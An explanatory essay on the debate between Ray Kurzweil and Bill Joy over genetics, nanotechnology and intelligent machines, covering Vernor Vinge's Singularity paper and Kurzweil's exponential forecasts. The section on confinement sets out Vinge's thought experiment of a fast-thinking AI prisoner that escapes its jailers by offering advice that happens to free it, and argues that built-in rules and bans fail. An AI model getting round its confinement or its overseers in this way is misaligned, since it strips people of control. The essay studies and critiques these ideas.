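# The debate between Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy over technology and human survival

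## How did the dispute between Kurzweil and Joy begin?

Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy, two American technologists, disagree over where genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent machines will take humanity. Their dispute started in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998 and became public in April 2000, when the technology magazine *Wired* ran Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) as its cover story. Kurzweil, an inventor, had forecast that machines would overtake human intelligence in the early twenty-first century, and that people would merge with them and come close to immortality. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, accepted much of that forecast but concluded that the same technologies could wipe humanity out, and that scientists should give some of them up.

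### What the two men had built

Kurzweil's field was pattern recognition, which involves getting machines to recognize printed letters or spoken words. His best-known invention is a reading machine for blind people, a tabletop-sized device that scanned a page, identified the letters and read the text aloud. Jacob Weisberg, who introduced him at the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), credited him with the first such machine and the first text-to-speech synthesizer. Kurzweil also founded companies around his inventions and sold several of them. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* lists the sale of his character-recognition company to Xerox in 1980 and of his music synthesizer company to the instrument maker Young Chang in 1990.

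Joy worked on the software and chips that other people's programs run on. He earned a degree in electrical engineering at the University of Michigan in 1975, then went to the University of California, Berkeley, where, as Dixon (2000) recounts in *Manifest Technology*, he led the design of the Berkeley version of Unix. Unix is an operating system, the software that runs a computer's hardware and lets other programs use it. Joy began by sending people with similar machines a few programs he had written, including vi, a text editor that programmers still used twenty years later. The collection grew into Berkeley Unix, and so many people wanted it that he never finished his doctorate, which he called a "success disaster".

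Joy helped found Sun in 1982 and became its chief scientist in 1998. He codesigned three microprocessor families there and contributed to Java, a programming language, and Jini, a system for connecting devices over a network. Kurzweil gave him more credit for Java than Joy gave himself. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) called Joy the principal developer of Java, and in the panel discussion *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he told the audience that Joy had invented it. Joy himself claims only that he enjoyed "participating in the creation" of such technologies.

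This career shaped how Joy thought about danger. He had spent two decades trying to make computers reliable and judged that they were "not nearly there yet", so he doubted that engineers could build something as powerful as a thinking robot and have it behave as planned. He had also learned from networks how copying gets out of control, since every machine that receives a message can send it on to others. On a network, the worst outcome is a disabled computer or a lost service, but in 2000 Joy worried about the same kind of copying in the physical world.

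### The meeting at Lake Tahoe

In the autumn of 1998, the writer George Gilder held his technology conference, Telecosm, at Lake Tahoe. The program included a discussion of Kurzweil's next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which was a few months from publication. The mathematician and philosopher William Dembski, who became one of the book's critics, recalls in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* that he moderated the discussion (Dembski, 2021).

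Joy spoke at the conference too, but he missed Kurzweil's talk and the panel that Kurzweil shared with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness. Afterwards Joy was sitting with Searle in the hotel bar when Kurzweil came over, and Kurzweil and Searle resumed their argument from the panel. Kurzweil said that technology would improve faster and faster and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this could not happen, because a robot could not be conscious.

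Joy had heard such talk before and had regarded it as science fiction. By his own account, he changed his mind because the speaker was Kurzweil, who had a "proven ability to imagine and create the future" and was calling intelligent robots a near-term possibility. Searle's objection, which concerns whether a person could survive as a machine, did not reassure Joy. Even a machine with no inner life might outcompete people for work, land and energy, and Joy came away worried about human survival.

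In *The 21st Century*, from a talk he gave in November 2000, Kurzweil (2001) said he had expected his exchanges with Searle to be more controversial than his dispute with Joy, and observed that fewer people care about consciousness. Kurzweil's and Joy's recollections of the evening they met agree on the place and who was there, but differ on what came next. In 2002 Kurzweil remembered Joy's article as coming out about eight months after the meeting, but it came out about a year and a half after. The longer interval matters because Joy read and talked a good deal during that time.

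### From the preprint to the essay

In the bar, Kurzweil gave Joy a partial preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Reading it made Joy more uneasy, because he felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome. Yet Kurzweil told the 2002 panel that he had decided to concentrate on the risks of technology in this book, because critics had faulted his first for paying too little attention to them.

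The passage in the book that troubled Joy most was headed "The New Luddite Challenge", after the English machine-breakers of the early 1800s. Its author argued that people might drift into depending on intelligent machines until they could no longer refuse the machines' decisions. The reader learns only on the next page that the author is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. One of his bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy had felt that he could easily be next. Joy described Kaczynski's actions as murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but he also "saw some merit in the reasoning" and felt that he had to confront it. He began handing friends the book, letting them read the passage and watching them find out who had written it.

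Kurzweil used the same device in *Promise and Peril*. He quoted an unnamed "observer" on how the good and bad parts of technology are bound together, then revealed that the observer was again Kaczynski. He agreed with Kaczynski on this point but disagreed about the balance of benefit and harm.

Around the same time, Joy came across *Robot*, by Hans Moravec, a founder of Carnegie Mellon University's large robotics program. Moravec expected robots to succeed human beings much as stronger species have displaced weaker ones. His view was harder to dismiss than Kaczynski's because Moravec did not oppose machines and had spent his working life building them.

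Joy then flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with Danny Hillis, whose knowledge of computing and physics he respected more than anyone else's. Hillis had cofounded the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines and started a foundation that was designing a clock to run for 10,000 years, so he was used to thinking about the distant future. Joy laid out the passages that had disturbed him. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This is a weak reply to Joy, because gradual change is what Kaczynski had described, and getting used to something is no evidence that it is safe. Hillis had also already made up his own mind, since Kurzweil's book quotes him as willing to trade his body for one of silicon if he could live to 200.

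Joy's essay covers much more than robots. Thinking about the three authors reminded him of *The White Plague*, a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, driven insane by the murder of his family, creates and releases a disease. Joy thought the world was lucky that Kaczynski had been a mathematician and not a biologist.

The bar conversation accounts for only part of Joy's essay, because its case on nanotechnology had a separate source. Joy had read and enjoyed the early books on the subject in the 1980s, and at a conference in 1989 he had urged its researchers to take the ethical questions seriously. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work, or at least not soon, and he turned to software for the Internet. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, circuits whose components are single molecules, had become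 practical. Joy wrote that this "radically changed my opinion about nanotechnology". He went back to the older books and was dismayed at how little he remembered of their warnings. The essay's case on nanotechnology therefore depended on Hasslacher's news, which could be right or wrong regardless of Kurzweil's forecasts.

### The main texts

- 1993: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicts the arrival of superhuman intelligence in an essay that now circulates online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*.
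- 1999: Kurzweil publishes *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.
- April 2000: Joy publishes *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired*.
- October 23, 2000: Kurzweil replies with *Promise and Peril* in the trade magazine *Interactive Week*.
- October 2005: the two men write a joint newspaper op-ed against the publication of a dangerous virus's genome.

Kurzweil organized his 1999 book around exponential growth rather than the "singularity", though readers now associate him with that word and can easily read it back into the dispute. In Vinge's sense, the Singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and human forecasts stop working. The word doesn't appear in the book's chapter summaries or have a glossary entry. Kurzweil does list Vinge's essay among his suggested readings, with the name misspelled "Vigne", and gives a link to a web page on Vinge's view of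 the Singularity. A widely circulated digital copy of the book opens with lines about the "Event Horizon of the Singularity", but two enthusiasts who distributed the file added them. Kurzweil put the word in a title six years later, with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

### The terms of the argument

Joy wrote about *GNR technologies*, meaning genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and he included intelligent machines under robotics. He grouped the three because each could lead to the danger he singled out, *self-replication*, which is the ability of an organism or device to make copies of itself that can also copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, but if a device and all its copies each make one copy per round, there are about a thousand devices after ten rounds, a million after twenty and a trillion after forty. In his glossary, Kurzweil calls self-replication necessary for making nanobots,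 robots of molecular size, because any useful job would take trillions of them.

Joy also grouped the GNR technologies together because he expected them to let a small group, or even one person with the right knowledge, cause harm on the scale of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He called this *knowledge-enabled mass destruction*. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and closely guarded information, and in the twentieth century biological and chemical weapons tended to require large programs. Joy expected the GNR technologies to require none of these.

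*Nanotechnology* is the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The physicist Richard Feynman sketched the possibility in a 1959 speech, and the engineer Eric Drexler developed it in *Engines of Creation*, the book that had impressed Joy in the 1980s. Drexler's central idea is the *assembler*, a hypothetical molecular machine that builds products atom by atom. An assembler could also build another assembler, which makes nanotechnology a case of self-replication.

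*Uploading* means transferring or copying a person's mind into a computer. In Dembski's summary of Kurzweil, we scan our brains, load the result onto a machine and live on as programs for as long as there is hardware to run them. Kurzweil expected the first workable scans to destroy the brain. He thought sufficiently detailed scans that left the brain unharmed would come somewhat later, but before 2050. Joy's term for uploading was "downloading" a consciousness.

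*Relinquishment* means deliberately giving up a technology or a line of research. Joy proposed to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", but he did not list them. Kurzweil took him to mean abandoning whole fields such as nanotechnology, a broader proposal than Joy's words strictly require. Kurzweil instead proposed *fine-grained relinquishment*, under which engineers forgo particular designs, such as devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment, while the rest of the field continues.

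### What they agreed on

Both men thought that self-replicating machines and superhuman intelligence were feasible within decades. Kurzweil told an audience in November 2000 that when he and Joy shared a panel, he very often ended up defending Joy, because someone would attack the feasibility of these scenarios and the discussion would get no further. He shared Joy's concern about self-replication and took some credit for alerting him to it. He also said they both thought technology "will and should progress".

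They were close even on the odds of human survival. Joy quotes Kurzweil as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" and adding that people had always accused him of optimism. Kurzweil could accept those odds and keep building technology, but Joy did not find them encouraging, and they left out disasters short of extinction.

Kurzweil thought they differed over the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how much technology to give up. That does not explain why two technologists who agreed on so much of the forecast disagreed about what to do.

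## How had Vernor Vinge already described both outcomes?

Five years before Kurzweil and Joy met at Lake Tahoe, Vernor Vinge described both of the futures they would debate in one paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, presented it in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He wrote that such intelligence might end the human species or might make people immortal, and he doubted that anyone could know in advance how to steer towards the better result.

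### The idea before 1993

Vinge came to the idea through fiction. The first story he sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), is about a chimpanzee that experimenters raise to human intelligence, and its ending touches on what might follow if people raised their own intelligence. He told Blaschke in a 2003 interview that he first used the word "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

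Vinge used the word in print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction lists this column as the earliest known use. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then go through a change nobody could see beyond, which he compared to the center of a black hole. He thought science-fiction writers were already facing this problem, because a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold technology back enough for the world to stay intelligible. In that passage the singularity is a limit on prediction, and Vinge takes no position on whether it would be good or bad. Ten years later he subtitled his paper "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era".

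### Four routes and a runaway

The 1993 paper lists four ways to create greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users, as a single superhuman mind. A person might become so closely linked to a computer that the person counts as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. People are part of the superhuman mind in every route except the first, so Vinge did not start by assuming a contest between people and machines.

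Vinge based his date on computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising such machines for thirty years, so Vinge committed himself to specific years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He moved the dates a little in conversation, and *A Scientist's Art* (Hafner, 2001) gives his most likely range as 2020 to 2040. In notes he added to the essay in 2003, which appear in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he called the original range reasonable.

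Vinge expected runaway growth in intelligence because intelligence speeds up problem-solving. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests a variation only by whether the animals carrying it survive. People can imagine an action and its results before they act, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A superhuman mind would run such simulations faster still. It could use them to design a more intelligent mind, which would then design the next one sooner.

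If the first generation took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, all the later generations together would take only one more year. Vinge gave no such formula, and his argument does not need infinite progress. It does need the designers to improve faster than the work of designing better minds gets harder. He offered little support for this beyond remarking that he saw no reason why it should not happen.

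Vinge credited two predecessors. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann, a founder of computer science, spoke of accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

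The statistician I. J. Good came closer in 1965, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge agreed about the explosion but thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He probably did not get the idea from Good's paper. In an interview for Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, Vinge said that the paper contained almost exactly his notion, but that he had probably not found it until the 1990s.

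Vinge expected to see signs that the singularity was approaching. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving fewer and fewer people doing anything truly productive, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever sooner. The singularity might still surprise even the researchers who caused it. He imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been catatonic and that they "were just tweaking some parameters".

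### What people would see if it never came

Vinge took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would never happen. He named John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose among the respected critics of machine intelligence. Joy later overheard Searle's argument with Kurzweil in the hotel bar. Vinge wrote more about hardware as a possible obstacle. In August 1992, Thinking Machines, the company Danny Hillis cofounded, held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. The participants generally agreed that a mind could exist on something other than a biological brain, but disagreed about how much computing a brain does.

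One minority thought that the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. The majority followed Moravec, who expected hardware to catch up in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than researchers generally believe, in which case the machines might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a factor of a thousand takes about 20 years to make up and a factor of ten billion about 66. As long as the doubling continued, even the largest gap would only delay the Singularity. But Vinge argued that the doubling might stop, because chips would become too complex to design without automating the design work. If engineers could not automate it, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. He wrote that people would probably see the result as a golden age, and that it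 would also be "an end of progress".

In 2003 Vinge decided that he had missed the strongest objection, which was that people might build hardware as powerful as a brain and never learn to organize it. He expressed this as a half-joking counterpart to Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power. In his version, the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware.

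S = k log H, where k is a constant

Each doubling of H then adds the same amount to S, so software improves only linearly as hardware improves exponentially. Vinge had no data for this rule, but it shows how hardware could keep improving at that rate without leading to a Singularity.

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, told an audience what such a failure would look like to people living through it. Large software projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could hide it. A bug in a fully automatic air-traffic system might bring a dozen aircraft to the same point at once. Customers who could not use faster chips would stop demanding them, manufacturers would slow down, and Moore's Law would fail even though engineers had hit no physical limit. He called the period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the Singularity was.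 He did not think this future was safe, because wars and environmental threats would remain.

### Why he thought bans would fail

Vinge wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Outlawing such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He mentioned the law in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* against building a machine in the likeness of a human mind as a fictional example of such a ban.

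The argument works best for small steps. A slightly better chip or program gives an immediate advantage, and hardly anyone would expect it to end the human era. The argument is less convincing for the last step, because Vinge also held that a superhuman machine would not be anyone's tool, so a government that believed him would see nothing to gain by finishing first. Vinge's own account supports the reply that no government could tell which step was the last, since even the researchers might not know. He did not test the argument against any real attempt to ban a technology.

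Vinge held this view for years. In a 1995 interview with Wired, he called human intervention a "weaker and weaker constraint" on technology. In 2007 he told Reason that governments would have a very hard time blocking the Singularity, "except for their power to blow up the world".

### Why he thought confinement would fail

Eric Drexler, whose book on nanotechnology had impressed Joy, agreed that superhuman machines were coming. He proposed to keep them behind physical barriers or rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought this was "intrinsically impractical". He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with only a limited flow of data to the outside, by jailers who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, Vinge argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that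 would happen to set them free.

At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the jailers' time, and three weeks outside give the prisoner more than 57,000 years. The advice matters as much as the speed, because the jailers keep the prisoner for its answers, and acting on an answer can give it a way out. This point is less clear in the version Vinge wrote for the *Whole Earth Review*, *Technological Singularity* (1993), where the prisoner just comes up with "a way to escape". The thought experiment is less conclusive than he made it sound. A prisoner would not learn what lies outside the house just by having more time to think, and jailers could refuse any advice they did not understand, although they would then get less use from the machine than a less careful rival would.

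Vinge himself made this last point about rules built into a machine's mind, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would favor the more dangerous model. His arguments against built-in rules and against bans both depend on this competition, so both would be much weaker if rivals could agree to limits and check on one another. He still found Asimov's dream wonderful. He imagined a willing servant, a thousand times as capable as its owner, that could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 percent of its time free.

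The prisoner in the house is superhuman only in speed, which Vinge called *weak superhumanity*. By *strong superhumanity* he meant a mind of a higher kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy living. A cleverly rewired dog, he allowed, might be different. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak form, and that people would make better guesses about the future by thinking about the strong one. A strongly superhuman mind also seems harder to confine, since its jailers would have to guard against ideas they could not have themselves.

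### Amplifying human intelligence

Vinge thought that even if people could neither prevent the Singularity nor confine its products, they could still influence how it began. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can set off. The approach he examined at greatest length was *intelligence amplification* (IA), which means using computers and networks to extend human minds to superhuman intelligence.

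He counted every improvement in access to information as a small step on this path. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. IA also looked easier than building a mind from nothing, because in human beings the hardest problems of development "have already been solved". Engineers could build on the brain without first working out everything it does.

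Some of the projects Vinge suggested were modest. Chess tournaments could admit teams of people and computers, office networks could help a group act as one organism, and portable interfaces could free people from their desks. He thought progress was fastest on the Internet, which might bring about the Singularity before anything else on the list. Other projects would connect computers directly to the nervous system. A brain link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick words from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would need to place a huge web of electrodes with great precision.

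Vinge had hoped that IA would be clearly safer, since people would take part in the change. By the end of the discussion he was sure only that the proposals "may give us more options". One of his informal reviewers warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Human minds were also shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, so a creature designed from scratch might be gentler. Even if the Internet woke up together with all of humanity, the result could seem like a nightmare.

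Twelve years later, Vinge (2005) made a more definite case in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, arguing that IA might let researchers keep up with events as the runaway approached, and let very large numbers of thoughtful people watch over it. His friend Mike Gannis had objected that if humans turned themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge accepted the danger and proposed to encourage public research and spread the benefits as widely as possible. That would help against a small elite, but it would not remove people's inherited aggression.

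### The worst future and the best

Vinge thought the new era could be "pretty bad". Humanity might become extinct, and even that might not be the most frightening possibility. He asked readers to consider how people treat animals. A superhuman world would still have uses for minds of about human ability, as controllers inside devices or as parts of larger minds. Some might only process signals. Others might be very humanlike, but with a single-minded dedication that "would put them in a mental hospital in our era". These minds might be the closest thing to a human being that was left.

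In the best case Vinge imagined, people could have everything they hoped for. Humans would become their own successors and remember where they came from. Those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and might even seem to be the masters of "godlike slaves". Immortality would be possible, or at least a life as long as the universe could support.

But even in Vinge's best case, immortality, the original person may disappear. He argued that a mind would have to grow to live forever, because otherwise it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person after a few thousand years. But he wondered what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown could have when it looked back at the person it started as.

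In both cases, strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to fit a problem. These abilities would let people "truly know one another", but they would also create partial minds doing jobs inside a larger one, which made the worst case frightening. Vinge concluded that the new era was too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes separate, unchanging minds with slow links between them. He expected some ethics to survive, and mentioned a rule he remembered from Good: treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you.

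Vinge's conclusion applies much better to merged and divided minds than to extinction. If everyone dies and nothing of them continues, the outcome is clearly bad under the old frame. The two futures look alike only if something of human beings survives in both.

### What Kurzweil and Joy shared with him

Kurzweil knew of Vinge's essay, but Joy's agreement with Vinge may come from common sources, because both men drew on Drexler and Moravec.

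Kurzweil agreed that improving hardware would lead to superhuman machines, and he predicted Vinge's best case. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) expected machine intelligence to match and then far exceed human intelligence, and people and machines to merge as a result. In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), he said that superintelligences would appear to unenhanced people as "their transcendent servants". Vinge called this one of the more plausible and relatively happy scenarios, but he was not convinced that any particular scenario was most likely.

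Kurzweil and Vinge differed over what the Singularity was. Kurzweil expected machines to pass human intelligence by 2029, but told the chat's audience that this would not yet be the Singularity. He put that in the mid-2040s, when intelligent machines, nanotechnology and other exponential trends would have combined. This is closer to von Neumann's accelerating progress than to Vinge's definition. Kurzweil also thought the Singularity would be unknowable only to outsiders, since people who merged with the technology could keep up. Vinge agreed that someone "riding the curve" would see no singularity. Kurzweil's version leaves out Vinge's concern that such a person might bring along old human aggression and might not remain the same person.

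Like Vinge, Joy warned of human extinction and of machines that no one can reliably control, but he expected trouble for a different reason. Vinge feared a machine clever enough to outwit its keepers, while Joy doubted that engineers could make anything so complex behave as planned. Vinge considered unmanageable software the best reason to think that the Singularity might never come. To argue for limits on research, Joy also had to set aside Vinge's argument that competition defeats every ban. Vinge had offered intelligence amplification as a safer path, but Joy gave it no comparable role.

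Joy added the dangers of self-replicating technology and of individuals using it to kill on a vast scale. Vinge's 1993 paper mentions nanotechnology only in passing and treats biology as a way to raise intelligence. Vinge had moved closer to Joy's concern by 2007, when he told Reason that terrorism would eventually threaten human existence if technology let "anyone having a bad hair day" devastate continents, though he thought nuclear war between states was the most likely threat.

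In his 2003 notes Vinge cited Kurzweil's book and Moravec's *Robot*, but not Joy's essay. He came closest to answering it in the September 2005 talk. Without naming Joy, he said there were "very good arguments" that banning forms of research was "an exercise in futility". He proposed working on the speed of the change instead. In a *soft takeoff* the transition would last years or decades, and he saw many reasons for hope. He placed Kurzweil among the writers who described this kind. In a *hard takeoff* the transition might take less than a hundred hours, perhaps at the climax of an arms race, and people could hardly plan for it. Slowing the arrival of superhuman minds would do little about Joy's other fear, though, because a designed disease or a self-copying device could cause a catastrophe before any such mind existed.

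## Which technological forecasts did Kurzweil and Joy share, and who rejected them?

Kurzweil and Joy both expected a cheap computer to match the raw computing power of a human brain within a few decades, Kurzweil in about 2020 and Joy in about 2030. Joy thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, and Kurzweil expected human-level machines in 2029. Joy considered the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years", and in *Promise and Peril* Kurzweil thought self-replicating nanotechnology was probably more than two decades away. Several prominent computer scientists rejected these forecasts. Most of them accepted that computers would keep getting more powerful, but they doubted that intelligent machines would follow, or that society would let engineers build them.

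### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil derived his dates from his *law of accelerating returns*, which holds that technological progress is at least exponential and that its rate also rises. In the 1999 book, he based the law on order, which he defined as information that fits a purpose. Doubling the size of a phone book adds information but no deeper order. In biological evolution, the purpose is survival, so a design that survives better has more order. According to the law, as order grows exponentially, the time between important events shrinks exponentially.

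Kurzweil attributed accelerating progress to feedback. Once DNA could record the designs that worked, evolution could build on them. People also record their inventions and use each generation of tools to make the next, so Kurzweil regarded technology as a continuation of evolution. The first cells took billions of years to appear, the main animal body plans tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Early tools took tens of thousands of years and the World Wide Web only a few. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) added a second feedback loop, in which people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and this investment raises the growth rate itself.

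Kurzweil's best measurements came from computing. For the book, he plotted 49 machines from 1900 to 1998 by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. Five were mechanical, three used relays, eleven used vacuum tubes, twelve used separate transistors and eighteen used integrated circuits. The chart's vertical axis rose by powers of ten, so exponential growth at a constant rate would appear as a straight line. The points formed a nearly straight line that bent slightly upward, because computers had doubled in speed every three years at the start of the century, every two years in the 1950s and 1960s, and every year by the late 1990s.

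Moore's Law covers only the eighteen machines with integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by about 2020, when the features of a transistor would be only a few atoms across, but he expected computing to keep improving. He argued that each hardware method, or *paradigm*, follows an S-curve of slow growth, very fast growth and leveling off, after which engineers move to another method. When they could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and keep the vacuum, for example, they turned to transistors. He expected the next paradigm to be circuits built in three dimensions, perhaps from tiny tubes of carbon, and he listed optical, DNA and quantum computing as further candidates.

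Critics of such forecasts often point to rabbits in Australia, which multiplied exponentially until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replied that technology draws on two resources with no comparable limit, its own growing order and the variety of the world around it. But four paradigm shifts in a century are a short record, and engineers may not find a new method when they need one. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) accepted that transportation had levelled off at the top of an S-curve, and said this was because better communications had met much of the need for travel. Even if he was right, the example shows that a new paradigm does not always arrive to restore exponential growth.

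The evidence that the growth rate itself rises is weaker than the evidence for growth. In the book, Kurzweil suggested a modest cause for the rising rate. Transistors were becoming both faster and more numerous, with speed and number each doubling every two years. Early designers gained mainly from the speed, but in the 1990s chips began to do several calculations at once, so designers gained from the numbers as well. That would explain why the doubling time fell from two years to one. It would also mean that the doubling time should stop falling once designers made full use of both gains.

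By 2001 he had a mathematical model for a continuing rise. He let V stand for the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these equations give ordinary exponential growth. He then added N, the amount that people spend on computing, and assumed that it also grows exponentially:

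dW/dt = c₂NV

Now the growth rate rises exponentially too, which Kurzweil called *double exponential* growth. The general formula he printed as the solution is slightly wrong, because it reduces to an exponential of time squared, in which the growth rate rises only in a straight line. The curve he fitted to the machines does have the form he described:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

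On this curve the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to a little over one year in 2000 and seven months in 2059. The model's weak point is N, the spending on computers, which can grow faster than the economy for decades but not forever. Once that growth slows, the model's basis for a rising growth rate weakens.

### Testing the "20,000 years"

Kurzweil thought most forecasters went wrong because they took an "intuitive linear" view of the future, assuming that progress would continue at its current rate. This assumption feels natural because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks almost straight and people soon get used to a faster pace. The "historical exponential" view accounts for the acceleration.

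Kurzweil's best example was the human genome. In 1985 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and some expected the rest to take hundreds of years. If the amount they transcribed had doubled every year, they would have finished in the fourteenth year. The project was scheduled to take fifteen years and, by his account, finished slightly early.

Kurzweil used the same contrast to defend Joy. On one panel, a Nobel laureate dismissed Joy's concerns by saying that nobody would see self-replicating nanotechnology for a hundred years. Kurzweil replied that a hundred years was a reasonable estimate at the current rate of progress, but that the rate was doubling every decade, so the work would take 25 years. His figure is right if progress runs at twice the current rate for the first decade, four times for the second and eight times for the next five years (20 + 40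 + 40 = 100). If the rate rises smoothly from its current level, the work takes about 30 years. Both figures assume that the laureate meant a hundred years of work at the current rate. If he had already allowed for faster progress, Kurzweil counted it twice.

Kurzweil extended this reasoning to the whole twenty-first century, which he expected to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting by decades gives roughly his number:

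10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

This method applies the speed reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. Smooth doubling from today's rate gives about 14,800 years. In *Kurzweil's Law*, Kurzweil (2005) equated the next 90 years with the previous 10,000. He seems to have counted by decades again, since nine decades counted this way add up to 10,220 years.

The choice of method matters much less than the doubling time. If the rate of progress doubled every twenty years, smooth growth would give the century about 900 years of progress, which is still remarkable but a small fraction of 14,800. There is also no unit for progress in general. Kurzweil estimated its pace from how often a *paradigm shift*, a fundamental change of method, occurs, and that estimate depends on someone's judgment about which changes count.

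Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fitted his curves. Kurzweil answered that the trends became clearer as he added more points, and asked whether Lanier thought any calculating device from about 1901 offered better value than the devices of 2001. This is a good answer for computing. Individual entries on the chart are open to dispute (Charles Babbage never finished the first of them, the Analytical Engine), but no choice of machines would hide an improvement of many trillion-fold. The answer is much weaker for a timeline that runs from the first cells to the World Wide Web, because the choice of events largely determines the shape of that curve.

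### The computing power of a brain

To turn the trend into a date, Kurzweil needed an estimate of how much computing a brain does. He assumed that most of it takes place in the connections between neurons:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 20 million billion calculations per second

He called the result, 2 × 10¹⁶, conservatively high, and noted that other estimates were ten to a thousand times lower. In 1997, $2,000 worth of chips designed for neural networks, which are computer simulations of connected neurons, could perform about 2 billion connection calculations per second. Doubling every year until 2020, or 23 times, would multiply that speed by 8.4 million, to about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He thought an ordinary personal computer would need until 2025, because its general-purpose calculations cost more.

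Kurzweil's 2001 essay gives two dates for when $1,000 of computing would match a brain, around 2023 in one list and 2020 in another passage. He also lowered his estimate of the brain's computing capacity. In the *Author Self Interview* for *How to Create a Mind*, he gives the figure from his 2005 book as about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, with a range up to 10¹⁶.

Such corrections hardly affect his argument because, with computing power doubling every year, a thousandfold error moves the date by only ten years. Even the factor of ten billion that a minority at the Thinking Machines workshop feared would delay it by 33 years, half the delay if computing power doubled every two years. The calculation could fail, however, if he is wrong to assume that one event at a connection is worth about one arithmetic operation and that little else in the brain matters.

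Joy expected that by 2030 engineers would be mass-producing machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. Kurzweil expected faster growth. He took Moore's Law to mean that computer power would quadruple every 24 months, because a chip would hold twice as many transistors and each would run twice as fast.

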